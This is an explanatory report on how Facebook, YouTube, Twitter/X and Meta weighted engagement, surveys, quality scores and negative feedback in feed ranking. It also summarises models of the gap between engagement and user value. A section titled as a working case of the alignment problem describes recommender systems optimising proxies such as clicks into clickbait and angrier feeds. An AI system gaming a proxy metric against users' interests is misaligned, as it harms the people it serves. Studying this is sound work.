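A false story may get a decent rating from the people who see it and still be rated lower than the political posts that replace it. Facebook had also already found that false political posts attracted many comments and reshares, so ranking by engagement favoured them. A survey that is only slightly better at separating true stories from false ones could improve on that ranking.

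The 12% drop in views of misinformation is one of the few public measurements of how a survey signal changed a feed, though most of those views remained. The test was short and did not show whether publishers would have adapted or whether people would have visited less.

By that autumn Facebook was citing the surveys in its defence. Reporters had been using Facebook's own tool, CrowdTangle, to publish lists of the Page posts with the most interactions. Meta's *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (2020) objected that interactions are not the same as views, and that the ranking can include other things, such as whether people say a post was worth their time. That was accurate, but Meta did not disclose how much the surveys counted in the ranking, so readers could not tell how much the feed differed from the lists.

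### News quality scores after the 2020 election

Facebook also gave news publishers secret scores for "news ecosystem quality", based on signs of how good their journalism was rather than on users' opinions of each post. These scores normally had little influence on the feed. In the days after the US presidential election of November 2020, as false stories about discarded and miscounted votes spread, employees proposed giving the scores more weight, and Zuckerberg agreed.

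Roose and colleagues report that large mainstream publishers such as CNN, NPR and The New York Times itself became much more visible, while highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible. The change was one of the emergency measures Facebook had prepared for a contested election. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said there had never been a plan to keep it, and John Hegeman, who ran the feed, said Facebook would learn from the experiment even if it reversed the change.

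The effect outside Facebook seems to have been small. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of desktop browsing by 1.3 million Americans. Daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the change, but their monthly traffic stayed almost the same. The measure was temporary and may have been too brief to affect monthly totals, and these sites also had readers who did not come from Facebook.

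The episode shows that the company could already change, within days, which publishers people saw by raising the weight it gave to its quality score. It was still unclear whether the company wanted to rank news by its own opinion of publishers once the emergency was over.

### Comments and shares stop counting for politics

Facebook turned back to users' opinions in April 2021, when Gupta announced that it would test several new surveys. One asked whether people found a post inspirational. Another asked whether they wanted more or fewer posts about a subject such as cooking, sports or politics, and Facebook would adjust the feed according to their collective answers. It also planned to ask what kinds of posts people wanted to see less of, starting with those that drew many angry reactions. These questions were closer to personal taste than the earlier question about whether a post was "bad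 for the world". Gupta added that engagement would remain one of the ranking signals.

Facebook had already begun to treat political posts separately. In February it temporarily reduced their distribution for a small share of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and then the United States (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). It exempted posts from official government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities. In August the company announced that it would put "less emphasis" on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback.

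The phrase "less emphasis" understated the change. A January 2023 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, found that Facebook had entirely removed those two predictions from the ranking of civic posts. A later internal document described the change as removing "all weight" on them. Two other platforms at the workshop also reported using modified ranking for political and health posts.

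Of the three invented posts from the start of this report, the political quarrel ranked first on engagement with a score of 0.52, of which 0.40 came from predicted comments. Without them it scores 0.12 and falls to last, behind the clickbait at 0.40 and the how-to article at 0.20. If the platform also gives the survey prediction a weight of 0.5, the article comes first with 0.55, the clickbait second with 0.50 and the quarrel last with 0.27. With the same survey weight but predicted comments still counted, the quarrel stays first.

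An undated internal Facebook note proposed ending the credit that posts received for predicted interactions further down a chain of reshares. It proposed this for all posts because the classifier for civic content missed much of that content in many "at-risk" countries. Under a rule limited to political posts, those the classifier missed could keep the credit. A rule for all posts avoids this problem but also removes the credit from non-political posts.

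### Meta mutes politics and then brings it back

The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, then went further. According to the Journal's report, which Election Law Blog quotes at length, Zuckerberg and the board grew tired of accusations of bias and censorship. In late 2021 they chose the most drastic of several options and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, including Fox News and CNN, then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Users disliked the result, and Meta backed away from muting all recommendations of political content.

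In May 2022 Meta reported that people in its tests said they saw less of what they did not find valuable. When it applied the lower weights on comments and shares worldwide that July, it called them an effective way to reduce the amount of political content. A feed can show less politics because it has lost good posts as well as worthless ones, and the Journal's findings suggest that the stronger demotion cut many of the good ones. Social Media Today, citing the Journal, put politics at under 3% of feed views, down from 6% around the 2020 election.

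In April 2023 Meta said it was still moving away from engagement in ranking political posts and giving more weight to surveys about what people found informative, meaningful or worth their time. It was also using the comments on a post to help judge whether the post was political. In early 2024 Instagram and Threads, Meta's text-based app, stopped recommending political posts from accounts users did not follow, unless users asked for them.

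Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 national US news organisations and found that reactions to them fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the publishers did not post less. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, rose over the same years, so a general decline in Facebook use is an unlikely explanation. The study can't separate the effect of removing comment and share predictions from the effects of Meta's other steps against news and politics, and it uses reactions as a stand-in for views.

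Talaga and colleagues also found that low-quality outlets lost the most, whereas the Journal reported that high-quality publishers had lost more views. The Journal's figures come from Meta's internal research on a particular demotion and compare publishers' views using Facebook's own categories, while Talaga and colleagues compare reactions over several years and use outside ratings of quality. Either way, demoting a whole subject is a crude way to raise the quality of what remains.

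Meta reversed its policy in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced in a video, "We're bringing back civic content" (Combs, 2025, *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed*). Meta promised what it called a more personalised approach. Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* reported that users of the two apps could choose to see less, standard or more political content, with "standard" as the default. Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, wrote that it had proved "impractical to draw a red line around what is and is not political content", which Facebook had been trying to do for at least four years.

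Meta now treats political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts people don't follow, according to its policy *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025. The policy gives no weights, so it is unclear whether predicted comments and shares again count in full. Meta still lists the "worth your time" survey among the sources of its predictions. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news had started to recover by 13 February 2025, especially for low-quality outlets. Their data end five weeks after Meta announced the change, and the recovery began around the 2024 election, so the new policy may not be the only cause.

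### YouTube's trained raters

YouTube relied on trained raters to decide which videos to demote. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", its term for videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos promoting a phony miracle cure for a serious illness, claiming that the earth is flat, or making blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would affect less than 1% of videos. People could still find the affected videos through search or from channels they subscribed to.

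Human evaluators assess a sample of YouTube videos using published guidelines. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouGov reports that each video gets about nine opinions and that certified experts check critical areas such as medicine. YouTube combines the answers into a score, trains a model to reproduce the evaluators' decisions, and applies the model to every video on the site. It demotes videos that the model classifies as borderline. Evaluators also rate how authoritative a video is, based partly on the speaker's expertise and reputation. A high score raises the video's position when the subject is news or information.

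In the United States, people spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. By March 2021 YouTube had extended the demotion to every market where it operated.

That is a much larger effect than the 12% in Facebook's test, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. YouTube's figure covers only viewing that came from this kind of recommendation. If those recommendations had supplied half of all borderline viewing, and the other half had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by 35%. YouTube also presumably identifies borderline videos with the same model it uses to demote them, so any video the model misses would be left out of the totals both before and after the change. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* later described research finding that most users don't see hateful videos on the site,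 but that YouTube can still strengthen echo chambers among those who do.

Satisfaction surveys could not have done the same. YouTube found that borderline videos satisfied only a very small portion of viewers, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views on average than videos claiming the earth is round. A model trained on surveys would learn this and keep such videos away from most people, but it predicts satisfaction separately for each viewer. Suppose a believer would probably watch a flat-earth video for 12 minutes and has a 90% chance of giving it four or five stars, while an astronomy lecture would get 6 minutes and a 60% chance. The flat-earth video is worth 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 valued minutes to this viewer, and the lecture is worth 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. A model that predicts satisfaction more accurately would therefore send flat-earth videos more reliably to the people who believe them.

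A quality score is the same for every viewer, so it can lower the video's rank for the believer too. In this example, YouTube would have to cut the video's score by more than two thirds to put the lecture first. The believer would probably say the video is good for the world, so asking that question would help only if the platform averaged many people's answers.

### Who is entitled to judge

YouTube's raters can check a medical claim against evidence, which most viewers have neither the time nor the training to do. Raters have less authority to judge whether a video is "insensitive or intolerant", since that is partly a moral question. YouTube says it does not remove borderline videos altogether partly because there is no clear consensus about misinformation, and what counts as misinformation can vary with a person's perspective and background. Users have a better claim to decide how much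 politics they want in their own feeds. But that does not obviously entitle a majority to decide how much everyone else sees, which a collective survey about topics can let them do.

Publishers on the right and left have accused Facebook of political bias. The Washington Times (2021) cited an internal study of two tools that Facebook used against misinformation and excessive posting. According to the study, removing them would increase traffic by 20% for Breitbart, 18% for The Washington Times itself, 16% for the Western Journal and 11% for the Epoch Times. Sites that Facebook classed as "very conservative" would gain the most. The left-wing magazine Mother Jones complained in *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020) that the company had deliberately hindered it. Facebook replied that it had not intended to affect individual publishers.

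Unequal effects are not enough to prove bias. Gizmodo describes a study by MIT and Yale researchers in which Republicans on Twitter were much more likely to be suspended than Democrats, but had also posted misinformation at a substantially higher rate. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could have produced the difference. However, if the people who define misinformation lean one way, the rule can be unfair even when it is applied evenly.

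Trying to avoid the accusation also has political consequences. According to Roose and colleagues, policy executives vetoed a tool that would have told people when they had interacted with false news, because they feared it would mostly notify people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Facebook also exempted Pages from a demotion of "hate bait", posts that provoke many hateful comments, after its policy team found that the demotion would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed both accounts, saying that the first tool had not worked as well as hoped and that the second could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents sabotage a Page by filling it with abuse.

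Rosen's objection to the second tool is good and would apply to a Page of any party. But a company that drops a rule because of which side it affects also makes a political judgement. YouTube's guidelines for raters are public, so outsiders can at least argue with the raters' decisions. Facebook kept its publisher scores secret, so a newspaper that lost readers could not find out whether its journalism, its politics or something else had lowered its score.

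## Theories of why engagement differs from what people value, 2020–2023

By 2020 the platforms had changed their feeds many times, mostly by trial and error and in response to complaints. Over the next few years, researchers built mathematical models of the gap between what people engage with and what they value. They used these models to explain how the gap can arise even on a well-meaning platform, and to suggest how to choose the weights that companies had been setting by hand.

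### An impulsive side and a reflective side

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform can't observe happiness, so it assumes that people do what they want and infers their wants from their behaviour, which economists call revealed preference. This method fails when people act against their own wishes, like a party guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the host takes the empty bowl as a sign that the guest wants more, the host will refill it.

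In the model, each user has two sides. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is reflective and decides whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
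- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave.

At first system 2 is interested and gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. The averages for the whole visit are therefore:

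items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and stays away. The table shows the results when v is 3 and W is 1.

| p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 12 |

Across the first three rows, the platform shows items that are harder and harder to stop watching. Sessions triple in length and the benefit to the user disappears. In the last row, the platform has found items that hold the user's reflective interest for longer. The average session is again six items, but the user gains 12.

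Engagement climbs steadily as p rises to 0.8, then drops to zero above that point because the user quits. The platform gets no warning from this user's sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

Content that hooks people can also be better content. Suppose v rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 increase in p. The net benefit then rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.88. A platform that reduced p to zero would make this user worse off.

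Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when viewers don't act on impulse. Suppose a short tutorial is worth 5 per item (v = 5) and has a 50% chance of keeping the viewer's interest after each item (q = 0.5). It holds the viewer for 2 items on average and gives a benefit of 8, after subtracting 1 per item for the viewer's time. A padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 holds the viewer for 5 items but gives a benefit of only 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it either hooks people more or holds their interest for longer but is worth less per item. If nothing on the platform is very hard to stop watching and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users too.

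### When a platform can tell the difference

A platform can't tell from average session length whether a user gains 12 or nothing, but it can also count how many people visit. People with better alternatives leave first. In the example, someone whose alternative is worth 1.5 per item quits once p passes two thirds, while someone whose alternative is worth 1 stays until p reaches 0.8. If the number of visitors falls while sessions get longer among those who remain, the platform is probably hooking people.

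This supports the companies' practice of giving retention more weight than clicks. But retention is a blunt measure in this model, because a user visits as long as the net benefit isn't negative. People who gain 3 and people who gain 12 both keep coming. A loss of benefit reduces retention only when some users' net benefit is already close to zero.

Changes to the app can also provide evidence. If many people leave as soon as they see a reminder to take a break, they had probably already stopped enjoying themselves. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

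Surveys help most directly. A platform can ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the example with v = 3 and q = 0.5, longer sessions always go with greater benefit if p is below 0.5, but if p is above 0.5, benefit falls as sessions grow beyond some length. Facebook and YouTube used survey answers to predict each person's opinion of each item, which takes many answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using fewer answers to find out where the platform can safely rely on engagement.

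A platform that finds it is hooking people still has to decide whether to stop. Simulations in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), which uses a different model, suggest that when engagement and users' benefit conflict, a platform that cares about the future almost as much as the present can choose a policy that is much better for users and lose little engagement.

### One explicit signal as an anchor

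Platforms record dozens of user behaviours, including session length. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, combined many of them using a method from psychology. Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from answers to test questions. Milli and colleagues likewise treated value as a hidden yes-or-no property, V, and estimated the probability that V is "yes" from those behaviours.

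The method needs an anchor, one behaviour whose connection with value the platform already knows. On Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often" button, which users are assumed never to press on something they value. Presses are rare, but the platform can use them to interpret all the other behaviours.

Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and people value half of them. They click on 400 and press "See less often" on 50, including 10 that they also clicked on. If we assume that all 50 were unwanted and are typical of unwanted notifications, then people click on about 20% of unwanted notifications, or 100 out of 500. The other 300 clicks were on notifications that people valued, so a clicked notification has a 75% chance of being valued.

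But the 50 notifications may not be typical, because people often click to find out what a notification is about before they press the button. Suppose people had therefore clicked on 20 of the 50, or 40%, but click on only 20% of unwanted notifications overall. A model that doesn't account for this habit will estimate 200 unwanted clicks instead of 100, and a 50% chance of value after a click.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with three days of data on how millions of users interacted with Twitter's algorithmically chosen notifications. When their model left out the link between clicking and pressing the button, a click implied a 32% chance that the user valued the notification. That was below the 50% they had assumed before seeing any behaviour, as if clicking were a sign of dislike. The results were more plausible when the model included the link.

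| Behaviour | Estimated chance that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 65% |
| Watches the video | 77% |
| Stays on the tweet for more than 6 seconds | 80% |
| Clicks on a link in the tweet | 84% |
| Replies | 93% |
| Stays on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The model also learned that the same behaviour can mean different things. When someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then used Twitter for a long time, the model estimated a 91% chance of value. When they clicked on it inside the app, the estimate was 64%, since they were already using Twitter. A formula that gives each behaviour a fixed weight can't make this distinction.

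To correct for people who click first, the model needed a separate estimate of how often people click on notifications they don't want. Milli and colleagues estimated this from notifications Twitter had sent at random, assuming nobody valued any of them. If people did value some, the model overestimates unwanted clicks and undervalues a click. They also chose the starting figure of 50%, so the order of the behaviours in the table is more informative than the percentages.

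The anchor can also fail. Facebook's "superhiders" hid posts they had liked to mark them as read, which violates the assumption that nobody rejects what they value. Positive anchors have similar problems, because Twitter users sometimes pressed "favourite" to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

Milli and colleagues reported no engagement figures, reasoning that engagement can't test a measure designed to differ from it. They checked whether the results made sense, but did not show that people were happier with notifications chosen this way. They also recommended comparing the results with survey answers, but did not report doing so. The 93% figure for replies needs that comparison because people also reply when they are angry.

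### Why a faithful signal can deserve a small weight

Most platforms still use fixed weights, partly because employees can understand and adjust them. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) works out what the weights should be in a simple case, where a platform ranks two items for a user who would value one more than the other. The paper describes each signal by three properties.

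Faithfulness is how much higher the predicted behaviour is, on average, for the more valuable item. Noise is the variance in the prediction across the different samples of data the platform could have trained its model on. Rare behaviours tend to have noisy predictions because the model has few examples to learn from. Robustness is how hard it is for the people who make the items to manipulate the behaviour.

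If nobody manipulates anything, the best weight for the user is proportional to faithfulness divided by variance:

wⱼ ∝ faithfulnessⱼ / varianceⱼ

One simulation has two signals, clicks and recommendations to other people, and weights each by its faithfulness divided by its variance. Clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 0.1, so their weight is 10. Recommendations have a faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 2, so their weight is 1.5.

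| Ranking rule | Weight on clicks | Weight on recommendations | Chance that the better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 1 | 0 | 98.7% |
| Recommendations only | 0 | 1 | 93.3% |
| Faithfulness only | 1 | 3 | 95.2% |
| Faithfulness divided by variance | 10 | 1.5 | 99.6% |

Weighting each signal by how well it reflects value is worse here than ignoring recommendations, because the noisier prediction then dominates. A modest weight on recommendations gives the best result, since they still contain useful information. If a platform collected enough extra data to halve the variance of the recommendation prediction, the best weight would double to 3. The same reasoning applies to survey answers, which may be closer to value than clicks but are much rarer.

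A signal can need a large weight even if its influence on the ranking is modest. If the platform measured recommendations on a scale 100 times smaller, their faithfulness would be 0.03 and their variance 0.0002, so the best weight would be 150, but their effect on the ranking would be the same. This is why a rare action such as hiding a post can have a large weight without dominating the feed.

The formula is less reliable when valuable items differ from one another, for instance when some get many clicks and others get many recommendations. In simulations of such cases, Milli and colleagues found that the formula's weights clearly differed from the best ones.

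They also tested the formula on public data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they ranked the links with at least 100,000 views, using weights calculated from the month before. They used the "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured the faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. The formula selected links with a higher total value than did weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's actual weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. It also selected less misinformation and better-rated websites, although neither was a goal.

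This is encouraging, but "love" was a convenient stand-in for value, and no user saw a feed ranked this way. Facebook had also added random noise to the public data to protect privacy. Its own records would lack some of the noise that the formula corrected for, so the best weights for those records could differ.

### What gaming changes

Publishers can make people more likely to click on an article without making it any better. In the model, two competing publishers face the same costs and so make the same effort to do this, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easy a signal is to game. Publishers are worse off, because they spend effort that gains them nothing, so the best weights for them emphasise signals that are hard to manipulate.

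The conclusion about users depends on the assumption that gaming clicks is equally easy for every publisher. A clickbait site with no reputation to protect has less to lose from a misleading headline than a newspaper does. Suppose that only the publisher of the worse item games clicks, enough to erase the difference between the two items' predicted clicks. The formula's weights then put the better item first only about 80% of the time, while ranking by recommendations alone does so 93% of the time. In this case, the platform should give clicks much less weight to serve users better.

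Milli and colleagues regard robustness as the hardest of the three properties to measure, because publishers need time to learn new ways to game the ranking. They suggest asking the publishers. Facebook received unsolicited evidence of this kind when BuzzFeed and European political parties complained about the weight it gave to comments.

### A working case of the alignment problem

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act in line with human values, worry about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal too literally. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post by Stray for the Partnership on AI, which Facebook and Google help to fund, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that a robot told to fetch coffee should not kill anyone on the way. A feed that fills with clickbait because it maximises clicks is a milder case that already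 exists.

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, counts a company's managers as part of the optimising system because they also try to raise a number. Facebook used meaningful social interactions as a proxy for well-being in both its staff's targets and its software. Stray believed, based on what Zuckerberg had told investors, that the measure came from user surveys. Documents leaked later show that it was a points total, which is even further from well-being than survey answers are.

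In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe a routine that many companies follow. Designers notice a problem such as clickbait, train a model to detect it, and adjust the ranking. This has worked for various problems, but it deals with them one at a time, often after they are widespread, and solving one can cause another. Ranking by time spent instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The routine also favours problems that designers and their friends happen to notice. Stray and colleagues would rather have systems learn values from the people they affect, who would help design the systems and could correct them directly.

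Recommender systems appealed to alignment researchers partly for practical reasons. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argue that work on these systems produces quick results, provides huge amounts of human feedback, and exposes methods to constant attacks by capable opponents such as intelligence agencies. They guess, with very low confidence, that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the alignment problem for artificial general intelligence. After a reader's comment, they conceded that the evidence of harm from recommenders was weak.

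One risk they list is that people might come to trust AI because their feeds had improved, even if the methods stop working on more capable systems. A company can also use better control over its feed to increase anger instead of reducing it.

The comparison is most accurate for the choice of goal. Partnership on AI expects this problem to be much easier than the general one, partly because a company can watch a feed and change its objective at any time. But managers may be slow to act, as they were with Facebook's angry reactions, and this supports Stray's decision to include managers in the system.

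### Survey answers are proxies too

All of these models need outside information to infer what people value from their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys, the Twitter model relies on a button, and the Facebook test relies on "love". Each of these can be wrong. A survey shown straight after a video may reflect the viewer's impulses. A platform that tried to minimise the time people regret could meet that goal by driving everyone away.

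Partnership on AI warns that optimising for survey answers alone is "likely to fail in predictable ways", and that any measure encourages cheating once it becomes a target. If video makers learned that a four-star rating raised their reach, some would beg for stars, as people running Facebook Pages begged for likes.

Stray and colleagues put more trust in informed, considered judgements. A platform could show people a summary of their past month's use, give them time to think, and ask how well it matched their goals. This has some support, since many people, looking back, say they watch more television than they approve of.

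People can also be mistaken when they look back, because they may describe the habits they wish they had or forget how much they enjoyed something. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's view is correct, and their model can't show that it is. Vendrov and Nixon point out that anger was a reasonable response to the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. Someone might sincerely ask for less upsetting news and then miss reports they needed to see. Milli and colleagues later used Twitter to test a ranking based on users' stated preferences.

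### People outside the model

The models also measure a post's value only to the person who sees it. If someone reflects carefully and still values a post that spreads hatred of their neighbours, it counts as a success in the models. Stray and colleagues compare such effects on other people to driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, where the residents may not use the app. Users also care about what other people see, which is one reason they report misinformation. Facebook tried to measure some of this by asking whether posts were "good for the world", but it asked only people who had seen them.

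Including everyone affected raises the question of how to settle their disagreements. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food-delivery service that let its drivers, donors, recipients and staff each build a model of their own preferences. Each model's choice then counted as a vote on who should receive each delivery. The service distributed food better, and the participants thought the new system was fairer.

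Those groups were small and shared a purpose. Partnership on AI acknowledges that it isn't obvious how a platform would ask a billion users what to optimise for, or even how to phrase the question.

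## Hide, dislike and "not interested" as ranking signals, 2021–2026

The 2020 model of Twitter notifications used one button, "See less often", to help infer what people valued. Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok had similar buttons. Pressing one is among the clearest signs of dislike a platform can get, but people rarely do it, so a feed that lowered posts only after complaints would lower very few. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook analysis from 2022 in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

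### From a rare complaint to a prediction

Platforms predict negative feedback the same way they predict clicks. A model learns from past use of the hide, dislike and "not interested" buttons which kinds of viewer reject which kinds of post.

Suppose people with habits similar to a viewer's saw diet advertisements disguised as news 10,000 times and hid them 20 times. The model would estimate about a 0.2% chance that this viewer hides the next one, even if the viewer has never hidden anything. If a hide has a weight of −50, the post loses 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 points, which cancels the gain from a 10% chance of a click with a weight of 1.

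Given the weekly totals of likes and "love" reactions that Merrill and Oremus reported, a rate of half a percent, or one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, would mean about 370 million negative reactions a week. A company can train a model on that many, but it can't learn much about a particular post that only 50 people have seen.

In a test, Facebook used what it called lightweight negative feedback, such as presses of the X in the corner of a post, to help predict how likely each viewer was to dislike a post. It then added the prediction to its ranking. Compared with a control group, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, ratings of whether posts helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

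I find this more persuasive than most of the published results on survey-based ranking, because Facebook trained the model on hides but judged it by survey answers. Fewer hides would have shown only that a model trained on hides can prevent them. People also reported understanding political issues better, which is reassuring because they could have used the X to remove politics they disagreed with, and that might have made their feeds more pleasant but less informative. Their reports don't show whether their understanding really improved. The gains are also modest. If the 3.3% is a relative increase and 40% of answers were favourable before, about 41.3% were favourable afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the length of the test or its effect on how often people visited.

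### "Show more" and "Show less"

Facebook said in April 2021 that it would ask people what they wanted to see less of. By October 2022 it was putting "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on some posts in people's feeds. Pressing "Show more" raises the ranking score of that post and similar ones, and pressing "Show less" lowers it.

When someone presses "Show less", Meta has to work out which other posts count as similar. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) gives the example of someone who presses it on a cousin's post about a new convertible. They may be tired of the cousin or of cars. One part of Meta's model turns a person's profile and recent activity, including earlier presses, into a list of numbers that represents their tastes. The other part does the same for a post, using its text, pictures, author and comments. Meta trains the two parts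 together to predict which button the person would press. If the viewer keeps liking the cousin's other posts, the model can use those likes as evidence that the viewer is tired of cars.

Someone might press "Show more" or "Show less" once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Meta therefore trains the model first to predict likes and shares, of which it has billions of examples, and then adjusts it using the much smaller number of button presses. The second stage can correct the first when someone likes a post and then asks to see less of it. A formula that counted only the like would show them more posts of that kind, but Meta thinks they may have seen enough.

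Meta also had to change what the model predicts. Models are usually trained to treat an action as a yes and its absence as a no. Suppose that 10,000 views of car posts produce one "Show more" and four "Show less", while 10,000 views of gardening posts produce four and one. A model trained this way would put the chance of "Show more" at 0.01% for cars and 0.04% for gardening, and neither figure would affect the ranking much. Meta instead ignores views where neither button was pressed and trains the model to predict which button someone would choose if they had to choose one. The predicted chance of "Show more" is then 20% for cars and 80% for gardening.

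This means the prediction no longer reflects how often people care enough to press anything, since five presses in ten million views would produce the same 20% as five presses in 10,000. The model also learns only from people who pressed a button, but Meta applies its predictions to everyone, including people who have never used the buttons. Google's correction for unanswered surveys dealt with this kind of bias, but Meta doesn't mention a similar correction here.

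### The weights that Twitter and X published

Twitter did not adjust its predictions of rare actions, but gave them very large weights. In 2023 it became the first major platform to publish the formula that combines its engagement predictions, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A like had a weight of 0.5. Landian News, in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

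A post that the viewer has a 5% chance of liking gains 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 points. A chance of about 1 in 14,800 that the viewer reports the post (0.025 / 369 ≈ 0.000068) would cancel this gain, as would a chance of about 1 in 2,960 of milder negative feedback.

A user's own press also had a direct effect on the author's other tweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* found a rule in the code that multiplied the scores of all of the author's tweets, for that user only, by

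multiplier = 0.2 + 0.8 × (days since the press) / 140

The author's tweets started at a fifth of their normal score, reached 60% after 70 days and returned to normal after 140. Even on the day the user gave the feedback, a tweet that normally scored more than five times as high as any other would still have come first, just as Facebook's highest-scoring posts stayed high in the feed after their scores were halved. The guide therefore overstates the effect when it describes it as removing the author from the feed for five months.

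PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that the code X released in January 2026 still gave predicted complaints negative weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X published the values of these weights on 13 August 2026. A like still had a weight of 0.5.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Chance that cancels a 5% chance of a like |
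|---|---|---|
| Block the author | −31.2 | 1 in 1,248 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | 1 in 1,728 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 1 in 2,352 |
| Report the post | −234 | 1 in 9,360 |

The formula uses the predicted chances of likes and reports and doesn't count those a post already has. Readers soon misread it, dividing 234 by 0.5 and claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected them the next day in a comment added to the code. X also explained that the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. Reports therefore take away, on average, less than 47% of what likes add (234 / 1,000 = 0.234, against 0.5).

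Rarity alone can't easily explain all the weights in the table, because people would have to block authors more often than they press "not interested". That is possible, but X may also regard "not interested" as better evidence about the post itself. The changes between 2023 and 2026 are just as hard to interpret. The weight on a report fell by more than a third while the weight on a like stayed at 0.5, but X now uses a different model. If that model produces higher estimates for reports, a smaller weight could have the same effect.

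Quarrels are much harder to push down than posts that people reject without replying to, so the large negative numbers can also give a false impression of how well the feed filters quarrels out. X gives a predicted reply a weight of 5, so the political quarrel from the start of this account, with its 8% chance of a comment, would gain 0.40 points from replies. About a 1 in 108 chance of the viewer pressing "not interested" would cancel that gain. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, the reply weight is 20 for an original post if the viewer and author follow each other. The chance would then have to be 1 in 27.

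When the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X rescales the total to a narrow range just above zero. The post then ranks below every post with a normal score, but X can still rank these low-scoring posts against each other. Keeping the scores positive also matters because X later lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by multiplying them by 0.75, which would raise a negative score, for example from −10 to −7.5.

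In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute approved of the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by taking a little time to teach the system what they don't want. It said more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. The published weights aren't enough to determine how well negative feedback works, because that also depends on how much the predictions change after someone presses a button. Outsiders have had to test this by pressing the buttons themselves.

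### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

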